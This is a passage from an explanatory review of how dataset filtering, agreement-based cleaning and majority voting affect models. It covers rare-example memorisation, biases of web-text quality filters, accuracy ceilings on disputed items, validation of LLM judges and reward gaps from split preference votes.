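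They prove that when data is abundant, the share of items to keep is fixed and the selector is excellent, it is best to keep the hard items if the labels are also excellent and the easy ones if the labels are poor. Hard items show most precisely where the boundary lies, but a labeler who has the boundary slightly wrong will mislabel mainly the items close to it.

These results concern which items to keep once a developer has decided to remove some. The researchers also ran simulations to test whether to remove any at all. They combined small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate labels, and compared keeping hard items with keeping a random selection. Keeping everything was best except when the dataset was large and the labels were accurate.

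An experiment on ImageNet followed the same pattern. One model labelled the images and chose which to keep for training a second model. Keeping easy images worked better when the first model had trained on only 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million and so gave better labels.

The theory assumes that every item has one true label, so it applies more directly to difficult translations or photographs than to comments with two defensible labels.

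Dohmatob and colleagues also use their theory to explain results from several projects that trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 questions, training on 59,000 selected solutions gave 53.3% accuracy, and training on only 1,000 of those gave 56.7%, a difference of one question. On a set of the hardest AIME questions, more data was generally better. Accuracy was 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million, although 10,000 examples from one source beat 114,000 from another. Because the projects used different data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a small selected dataset can look sufficient on average and still leave a model far behind on the hardest questions.

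## What is lost when rare and unusual examples are filtered out

Developers may discard an example because it is unusual, even when annotators agree completely on it. The loss often doesn't show in average accuracy, because few test items resemble the discarded example.

### How undisputed examples leave a dataset

Imagine 10,000 animal photographs that include a single kiwi, correctly labelled "bird". Several routine steps could remove it.

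Outlier removal discards items that differ from most of the others. One version uses a model to turn each photo into a list of numbers, groups photos with similar numbers into clusters, and deletes photos that lie far from every cluster's centre. A kiwi has no visible wings and has fur-like feathers, so a photo of one may lie far from the photos of sparrows and gulls and be deleted.

Loss-based cleaning treats a high loss as a sign that a label is wrong. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the recorded label. If a model trained on the other photos gives a correctly labelled kiwi a 5% probability of being a bird, the loss is 3.0. A hedgehog mislabelled "bird" might also get 5%, so a rule that deletes every photo with a loss above 2 would remove both. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled items and useful items from rare groups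 as statistically indistinguishable during training. Confident learning has a similar weakness because it also compares labels with a model's predictions.

Developers sometimes merge categories that are too small to train on. In a dataset labelled by species, kiwis, emus and cassowaries might all become "other bird". The photos stay, but nobody can use the labels to count the kiwis or measure how well a model recognises them. A later filter could delete every kiwi photo without anyone noticing.

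Quality filters can also remove rare examples from the web text used to train language models. They score each document by how closely it resembles a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, and keep the highest-scoring documents. A document can score badly because it is spam, but also because its subject or style is rare in the reference corpus.

### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model often has to memorise single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Each category contains many subtypes, such as different species, poses and backgrounds. A few are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n items, some subtypes will appear exactly once. Memorising that one example improves accuracy on about 1 in n future items if the subtype makes up about 1 in n items in the world,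 but achieves almost nothing if the subtype is far rarer. The dataset contains one example either way, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the data.

For a numerical illustration, suppose that a model classifies a subtype correctly if it has trained on at least one example of it, and wrongly otherwise. The world contains 1,000 uncommon subtypes and 50,000 freakish ones, along with common subtypes that make up the rest of the photos. A dataset of 10,000 random photos would contain, on average:

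| | Uncommon subtypes | Freakish subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each subtype | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Subtypes that appear exactly once | 368 | 495 |
| Future photos the model gets right by memorising those examples | 3.7% | 0.05% |

Deleting all 863 of these photos would lower accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points, even though 495 of them are nearly worthless. Deleting only those 495 would be better, but nothing in the dataset identifies them.

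Feldman proves a general version of this. If α is the frequency of a subtype, the average benefit of fitting an example that is the only one of its subtype is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over subtypes. This is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. It is about 0.43/n in the example above. Feldman also calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. There, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten equally common labels, a model that fails to fit those examples would be about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible model.

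The argument extends to some mislabelled examples. If someone labels a sparrow "mammal" but hundreds of other sparrows are labelled correctly, a model should ignore the mistake. If the data contains only one kiwi, its label is the only direct evidence of how to classify kiwis, so a model should learn that label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Cleaning is therefore riskier for rare kinds of item than for common ones.

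All this assumes that the model can't infer the label from other subtypes. The harpsichord review mentioned earlier is rare, but a model that has learned the word "wonderful" from other reviews can label it correctly without training on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, adds that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

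### What removing memorised examples costs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined how strongly a model memorises an example as

P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

If a model classifies the kiwi correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.85. Measuring the score directly would require millions of training runs, so the researchers trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

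On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, perhaps partly because the high-scoring images included mislabelled photos and useless outliers as well as unusual but informative ones.

The effect is much clearer on test images that depend on particular training images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a test image. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on only one training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and retrained the model 100 times.

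| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| The other 9,112 | 76.4% | 76.3% |

The last row follows from the other two. Nearly all the damage fell on the 888 images, and it looks minor when averaged over the whole test set.

The researchers selected those 888 images because they depended on the removed images, so a large drop on them was expected. The number of such images is more informative. Some of the pairs are artefacts of how people collected the photos, and the strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influences, and most of those showed similar-looking subjects from separate sets of photos. The researchers found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that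 vary much less.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as further support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, deleting an example may worsen the model's performance on more than just the inputs that closely resemble it.

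### Whose writing web filters remove

Web text has no gold labels, but developers still decide which documents to keep. C4, an influential corpus, came from an April 2019 web snapshot. Its developers deleted every document that contained any word on a blocklist of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed. Only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist often removed offensive or sexual text,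 as intended, but it also removed discussions of subjects like same-sex marriage.

The blocklist removed 42% of documents that a dialect classifier labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled as White-aligned English.

The classifier was trained on tweets and is inaccurate on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts that the classifier scored at 50% to 60% probability, and in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a group that includes many documents not written in the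 dialect.

Quality filters depend on their reference corpus. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from its published description. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared the scores with data on each school's area.

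Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small when the researchers controlled for the others. The average score rose by one percentage point if the urban share of the population was 14 points higher, if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or if home values doubled. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

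Subject matter made a much larger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets did not differ significantly in score. For essays from an English proficiency test, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. These results suggest that the filter mainly measures how closely a text matches the subject and style of its reference corpus. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) finds the same weakness in a newer kind of filter that scores educational value, since rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score.

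### What later corpora did

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and their data. Some developers replaced blocklists of words with toxicity classifiers or lists of banned websites. The developers of Dolma, an open corpus, tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which few others had done. More recent reports generally disclose less. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality text but gives few details.

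Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among the Western women whose mentions this and similar filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of this gap comes from material the filters were meant to catch. A quality filter based on Wikipedia removed more mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%), so which group loses more mentions depends on the filter. The quality filter also kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, which makes filtering for quality a poor way to remove abuse.

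Deas and colleagues searched 12 corpora for African American English and found very little in any of them. It made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version that keeps only educational text. They also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 scored texts classed as African American English lower than texts classed as White-aligned English. But these comparisons relied on the same dialect classifier, with a cutoff of 80%, and native speakers had confirmed less than a third of the C4 texts above that cutoff. A filter that correctly rejected a misclassified text, such as a list of rappers' names, would therefore look biased against the dialect.

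Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these sentences, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sample leaves out every sentence that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Two linguistics students judged a separate set of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure probably makes the filters look worse than they are.

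### The case for removing data

Many training examples are redundant, and removing them can save computation with little loss of performance. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) examines which examples to keep when a dataset is larger than necessary. Its theory, like the later one by Dohmatob and colleagues, concerns a classifier with a straight boundary, but it assumes correct labels and focuses on the amount of data. It recommends keeping the easy examples when data is scarce, because they show roughly where the boundary lies, and a model must learn this before it can learn from exceptions. When data is plentiful, the model learns the rough position anyway, so hard examples near the boundary are more useful. The best choice changed in the same way when the researchers trained an image classifier on different amounts of CIFAR-10.

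On ImageNet, training on the hardest 80% of images worked about as well as training on all of them. Of the existing measures for choosing those images, Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score worked best. This fits the long-tail argument, because the images that developers could safely drop were those a model can predict from the rest. Outlier removal and loss-based cleaning instead delete the images that are hardest to predict.

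Every pruning measure that Sorscher and colleagues tested made rare categories rarer, which lowered accuracy until they partly rebalanced the categories. A preliminary check found no large differences in how pruning affected individual ImageNet categories, but a category average can hide a loss on one subtype. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of a dataset or less. When data is scarce, keeping easy examples improves average performance by giving up on unusual cases.

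Quality filtering also raises average scores. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reviews evidence from GPT-3 onwards that quality classifiers significantly improve language models. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports substantial gains from filtering Romanian web text, though the filter left too little text to train a large model optimally.

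### Average accuracy and accuracy on the tail

Filtering can raise a model's average accuracy while making it much worse on rare items. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 71% on the 99% of test items that are common, and lowers it from 60% to 30% on the remaining 1%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 69.9% to 70.6%.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained language models with 350 million parameters on web text, keeping only the documents that a quality classifier scored highest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter and kept fewer documents. They also split one of their reference corpora into ten groups by quality score and measured how well the models predicted the text in each. Stricter filtering improved predictions for the highest-scoring group but made them sharply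 worse for the lowest-scoring one. With the strictest filters, models sometimes predicted the reference corpus as a whole less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

This happens because a quality classifier ranks documents by a ratio:

(how common such text is in the reference corpus) / (how common it is on the web)

Suppose that how-to guides make up 10% of the reference corpus and 5% of the web, while physics lectures make up 1% and 0.1%. Guides are then twice as common in the reference corpus as on the web, and lectures are ten times as common. A strict filter favors the higher ratio, so it keeps the lectures and drops the guides, even though guides make up ten times as much of the reference corpus as lectures do. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this is often useful, because the parts of a reference corpus that most resemble ordinary web text are probably worse. The lowest-scoring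 group of text in their study may therefore contain a lot that a model has little need to predict. They did not measure dialects or social groups, so their results show a trade-off between kinds of text but not which people it harms.

In their audits of dialects and identities, Dodge, Gururangan, Deas, Stranisci and their colleagues measured which texts filters remove or score poorly, but they did not train matching models with and without those texts. Dodge and colleagues expect models to perform poorly on text from and about the groups whose documents are removed. That is plausible, especially given the CIFAR-100 results, but a language model might still learn much of what it needs from related text.

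*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that a widely used quality filter probably favours prose over computer code, and that models trained on the filtered web text were worse at predicting code. Supplementing the filtered text with code selected for variety partly repaired this weakness and gave the best overall performance of the mixtures tested.

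## How models behave on disputed items and how test sets can hide it

Average accuracy can hide poor results on disputed items, as it does on rare ones. Models do far worse on items that divided the annotators. But the gold labels for those items are less reliable, so even a perfect model would have some answers marked wrong.

### Accuracy by level of agreement

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", and they disagreed on about half of the posts. One BERT model learned from the majority labels. Another learned from soft labels, so a two-to-one vote became a target of 67% and 33%. Both were right on about 80% of the test posts on which annotators agreed but about 58% of the disputed ones, a gap hidden by their overall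 accuracy of 69%.

Careless reading probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs where one annotator chose "hate speech" and the other chose "offensive", their highlights overlapped by at least half.

Language models show a similar pattern without any training on the dataset. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 whether tweets were offensive. They used all 10,753 tweets from the collection behind *Agreeing to Disagree*, each with five labels. These are the results for five of the models:

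| Model | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92.6% | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| o1 | 92.0% | 77.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 68.2% | 55.2% |

Across the 12 models, accuracy ranged from 79% to 94% on tweets where annotators all agreed, but only from 54% to 60% on tweets where they split three to two. Better models therefore had a much smaller advantage on the split tweets.

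### The highest score a model can reach

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive and 40% would not. The best a model can do is always answer "offensive". If the gold label is the majority of five random votes, it will be "offensive" only about 68% of the time, so the model will score about 68% on comments like this. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators would agree, which is 52%.

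The ceiling is lower on comments that received a three-to-two vote. The chance of three votes for "offensive" and two against is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, and the chance of the reverse is 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.230. "Offensive" therefore wins 0.346 / (0.346 + 0.230) = 60% of the three-to-two votes. The same calculation gives the best possible score for other divisions of opinion:

| How people divide | All comments | Four-to-one votes | Three-to-two votes |
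|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 68% | 77% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 84% | 93% | 70% |
| 80 to 20 | 94% | 98% | 80% |

If every three-to-two tweet divided people 60 to 40, GPT-4o's score of 60% would be the best possible. Some of the tweets probably divide people less evenly, which would raise the ceiling. ChaosNLI collected 100 new labels per item, and these often overturned a three-to-two majority. A model that always gave the new majority label would have scored only 75% on the SNLI pairs and 68% on the MNLI pairs against the old gold labels. If the tweets are similar, the ceiling is roughly 68% to 75%, so GPT-4o fell 8 to 15 points short of it on three-to-two tweets, compared with about 6 points on unanimous ones. Unreliable gold labels would then explain most of its 34-point drop.

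They don't explain all of it. Lu and colleagues also found that the models leaned towards the label "offensive". On tweets that three annotators had called inoffensive and two had called offensive, the models matched the majority only 46% of the time.

The same ceiling applies to the HateXplain results. When annotators split two to one between two labels, the best possible score is the true share of people who hold the more common view, so no training method could get close to 80% accuracy on the disputed posts unless most of them divided people about 80 to 20. Muhumuza and colleagues tried a third model, with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators, and it scored 83% on agreed posts and 55% on disputed ones. They conclude that changes to training can't fix the problem and that annotation itself must change, for example by replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive"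 with a scale of harm. But their results are weak evidence about the training methods, because the researchers scored every model against majority labels.

### Scoring a model against individual people

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing each prediction with the views of individual annotators. If a model calls a comment toxic and 65% of people agree, it gets 65% of the credit. Raw votes would overstate how much people disagree, because some votes reflect slips or passing moods. The method therefore estimates each annotator's primary label, the one they would give most often if they could judge the item afresh many times.

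The estimate relies on annotators who judged the same item twice. If an annotator departs from the primary label with probability f each time, the two answers will differ with probability

r = 2f(1 − f)

so that

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few items have many repeated judgments, so items with similar vote shares are given a common estimate of f. If there are two labels and a share p of an item's votes are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

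p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

A negative result counts as zero. When nearly everyone agrees, this removes the few dissenting votes altogether, as a majority vote would.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments with about 100,000 repeated judgments. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, p* is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. They then draw ten primary labels for each comment according to these shares and calculate the usual scores against them.

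The researchers used the method to score an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. An ordinary test would give this model 100%. Its accuracy against individual people was much lower on some tasks:

| Task | Against all raw votes | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photos | 90.1% | 91.1% |
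| Meanings of ambiguous words | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On Jigsaw, the imaginary model's AUC fell from 1 to 0.734. Its recall was 0.494, which means about half of people's "toxic" judgments were about comments that the majority considered harmless. A real model's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, almost the same as the imaginary model's, so disagreement between people accounts for most of its drop. Gordon and colleagues treat the imaginary model's score as the highest possible. That is true for accuracy, but AUC measures ranking, and a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher than one that only answers yes or no.

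The corrected scores also depend heavily on f. For datasets without repeated judgments, the researchers estimated f from how well similar annotators' answers predict each person's answers. On Jigsaw, this method gives the imaginary model an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. The credibility figure also relies on this method and covers only 50 articles.

To check the correction, they used 577 comments that at least one annotator had judged three or more times, and took each person's most frequent answer as the true primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured against the ordinary votes and accuracy measured against these labels, and only 36% of the same gap in AUC.

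### Confidence on items that divide people

A model can predict the majority label correctly without reflecting that people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence matches the gold label, so its confidence looks justified even though 40% of people disagree.

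In the HateXplain study, the BERT model trained on majority labels was often confident in its wrong answers, averaging 71% confidence in them on posts that annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Soft labels reduced this to 65%, and for the model with an output layer for each annotator it was 50%. But that model averages 106 sets of predictions, which tends to lower confidence on every post, so the 50% doesn't show that the model recognised the disputed ones.

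Lu and colleagues measured language models' confidence by asking the same question at five temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. They compared the share of "offensive" answers with the share of annotators who voted "offensive". On tweets that split the annotators three to two, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.193. A model that answered "offensive" exactly half the time would have an error of 0.01, while one that always gave the same answer for a given tweet and matched the majority on 60% of tweets would have an error of 0.24. GPT-4o was therefore much closer to complete certainty than to the annotators' division.

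Giving GPT-4o labelled examples in the prompt made it more accurate but not better at reflecting disagreement. With examples on which annotators were unanimous or split four to one, its accuracy on three-to-two tweets in the test set rose from 60.9% to 63.9%, but its squared error also rose, from 0.192 to 0.203. Every set of examples the researchers tried increased this error, and three-to-two examples increased it least.

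*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure of confidence from dataset cartography, which is the average probability a model gives the gold label during training. On three datasets of toxic language, this measure had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 with annotator agreement, so the models scored lower on disputed items. But a model that is certain of the wrong label also scores low, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding above.

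### Predicting how people will divide

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may be a poor way to find out whether it can predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues also asked models directly what share of annotators would choose each label. In 98% of comparisons on the most disputed items, these direct estimates predicted the vote shares better than ten sampled answers did. GPT-4o might therefore have predicted the split if asked directly, even though its repeated answers were steady.

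The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first, with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers train R1-style models to reason at length by rewarding them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. For each of five datasets, the researchers selected 200 items on which at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual vote shares, so lower is better. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on each dataset's vote shares.

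| Dataset | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, with reasoning | R1-style | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (HelpSteer2) | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Asking a chat model to reason helped on all five datasets. The R1-style models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but on four datasets they did better than chat models that didn't. They lost most of this advantage when the prompt included examples, and reasoning for longer rarely helped them. The results were mixed on random samples of all items.

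Always predicting an even split would have given a gap of at most 0.17, because the minority share on every selected item was between a third and a half. Every language-model average in the table is worse than that. ModernBERT's 0.094 on HelpSteer2 is not clear evidence of understanding. On a random sample from that dataset, its predictions had almost no correlation with how much annotators disagreed (0.003, compared with 0.23 for the best language model), so it may have predicted a fairly even split for most pairs.

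Ni and colleagues read the reasoning behind 40 predictions on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart differed. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer causes this, but they did not test that explanation. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

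### Recognising an ambiguity and asking about it

The best response to some questions is to say that it depends. "What is the occupation of George Washington?" could be about the American president or a jazz trombonist born in 1907. The answer to "Which COVID-19 vaccine was the first to be authorized by our government?" depends on where the person asking lives. Such questions are common. Liu and Roth describe AmbigQA, a dataset whose creators found that more than half of a set of ordinary factual questions were ambiguous.

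*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker means, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A clarifying question can usually resolve an ambiguity, because the user knows what they meant (for example, which George Washington), but it may not help with vagueness if the user has no precise definition either.

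Recognising that a question depends on context is easier for models than answering it. Liu and Roth report research in which pretrained models detected such questions accurately but performed well below people when the answer depended on the date. In response, researchers have built systems that look for ambiguity before answering, and separate models that decide when to decline. A classifier that must choose "offensive" or "not offensive" cannot flag ambiguity or decline to answer. A test that accepts only one answer per question marks a sensible request for clarification as wrong.

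### The link to filtered training data

Most of these results show how models behave on disputed items, but not that filtering or majority voting caused the behaviour. Muhumuza and colleagues kept the disputed posts in the training data for all their models, and accuracy on such posts was still low. The filtering experiments described earlier are more direct evidence, though some of their effects were small. Lu and colleagues report that training language models on disputed tweets improved both accuracy and the match with human judgment.

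There is fairly direct evidence that reducing votes to one label increases a model's confidence, because the HateXplain models were trained on the same posts, with either majority labels or soft labels. An effect on clarification is only an inference, because none of these studies compared similar models trained with and without examples for which "it depends" would be the best answer. Agreement filters remove many of these examples, so a model trained on the rest may be less likely to give that answer.

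### Whether benchmarks should include hard items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, argue that benchmarks should contain only items on which annotators agree. They use the same model as the theory of hard case bias, in which annotators all agree on easy items and label hard ones as if by coin toss. A benchmark is supposed to show which of two algorithms is better, but on hard items one algorithm outscores another only by luck, because the labels are random.

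Some of the labels annotators agree on are also guesses. If two annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, they have probably agreed by chance on about 100 others. That number could plausibly be as high as 125, nearly 14% of the 900 agreed items. Two algorithms that handle the easy items equally well could then differ by up to 35 correct answers through luck alone. The limit of 35 is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 16.

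Using more annotators makes the agreed items much cleaner. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, the researchers can be 95% confident that the annotators agreed only by chance on no more than about 5% of those 660. Kappa for the whole dataset would be only about 0.64, which many projects would consider too low. The researchers would keep the hard items, which they consider useful for improving a theory, and add them to the benchmark once a better theory settles their labels.

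However, removing disputed items can change a score considerably. GPT-4o was right on 80.4% of the tweets in Lu and colleagues' study. The same answers would score 88.5% without the tweets that split annotators three to two, and 94.0% on the unanimous tweets alone. Gordon and colleagues object to this kind of filtering because people will keep posting disputed comments after a model is in use, and many of them will disagree with its decisions. *Agreeing to Disagree* also asks how far the high scores in a competition on offensive language reflected high agreement in its test set.

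A test set limited to items annotators agreed on is better for comparing algorithms on questions with settled answers, but it can't be used to predict how users will receive a moderation tool. Researchers can still test models on disputed items, where majority labels are unreliable, by scoring predictions against vote shares. ChaosNLI showed that vote shares can be stable even when people are evenly divided, but measuring them takes far more labels per item than most benchmarks have.

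### Validating automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' responses, and they usually validate a judge by checking how often it matches human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when a single person considers more than one rating reasonable. Most rating tasks hide these cases by forcing each person to choose one option. The researchers instead ask each person for a response set, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply.

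Suppose that 20% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% accept both. If everyone who accepts both chooses "toxic" when forced to pick one, the vote is 50 to 50. A judge that accepts the same labels in the same proportions might choose "not toxic" whenever it accepts both, and its answers would then be 20% "toxic" and 80% "not toxic". The judge would look inaccurate even though the sets of labels it accepts match people's perfectly.

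Forced choices also can't show how many people accept both labels. A 50–50 vote could come from the people in this example or from two equal groups who each accept only one label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination, such as "maybe" for comments that could reasonably receive either label.

With response sets, the researchers can compare how often people and the judge accept each rating. In the example, 50% of people accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic". The judge's users can then decide how to treat comments that fit both labels.

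The choice of validation method can change which judge looks best. In a toxicity task from the first version of the paper, forced-choice validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. Validation with response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. In the conference version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge chosen by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

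## What reward models learn when people prefer different answers

In most preference data, an annotator compares two responses and has to pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a single score. When annotators disagree, the scores depend on whether the model trains on every vote or only on the majority label.

### How a six-to-four vote becomes a reward gap

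Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap.

Suppose ten people compare two responses, and six prefer A. If the model trains on all ten votes, its loss on the pair is

L(d) = −6 ln σ(d) − 4 ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, at a reward gap of d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Any larger gap raises the loss on the four votes for B by more than it lowers the loss on the six votes for A.

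If the model trains only on the majority label, the loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, just as it would after a vote of ten to none, until something else stops it, such as the end of training or the effect of other pairs.

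A real model also applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs, which limits the gap, but majority voting still makes people look more united than they are. If people split 60 to 40 on a whole class of pairs and five annotators judge each pair, the more popular kind of response will win about 68% of the majority votes, so majority labels lead to a gap of about 0.77 instead of 0.41. If people split 70 to 30, the gap is about 1.64 instead of 0.85.

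Even a correct reward gap does not ensure that a language model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. When training includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, the training objective is maximized by multiplying each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, a gap of 0.41 in favor of A makes it write A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

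### What divides annotators

*Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets built mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of its 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, including the disputed pairs that its public release left out. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one.

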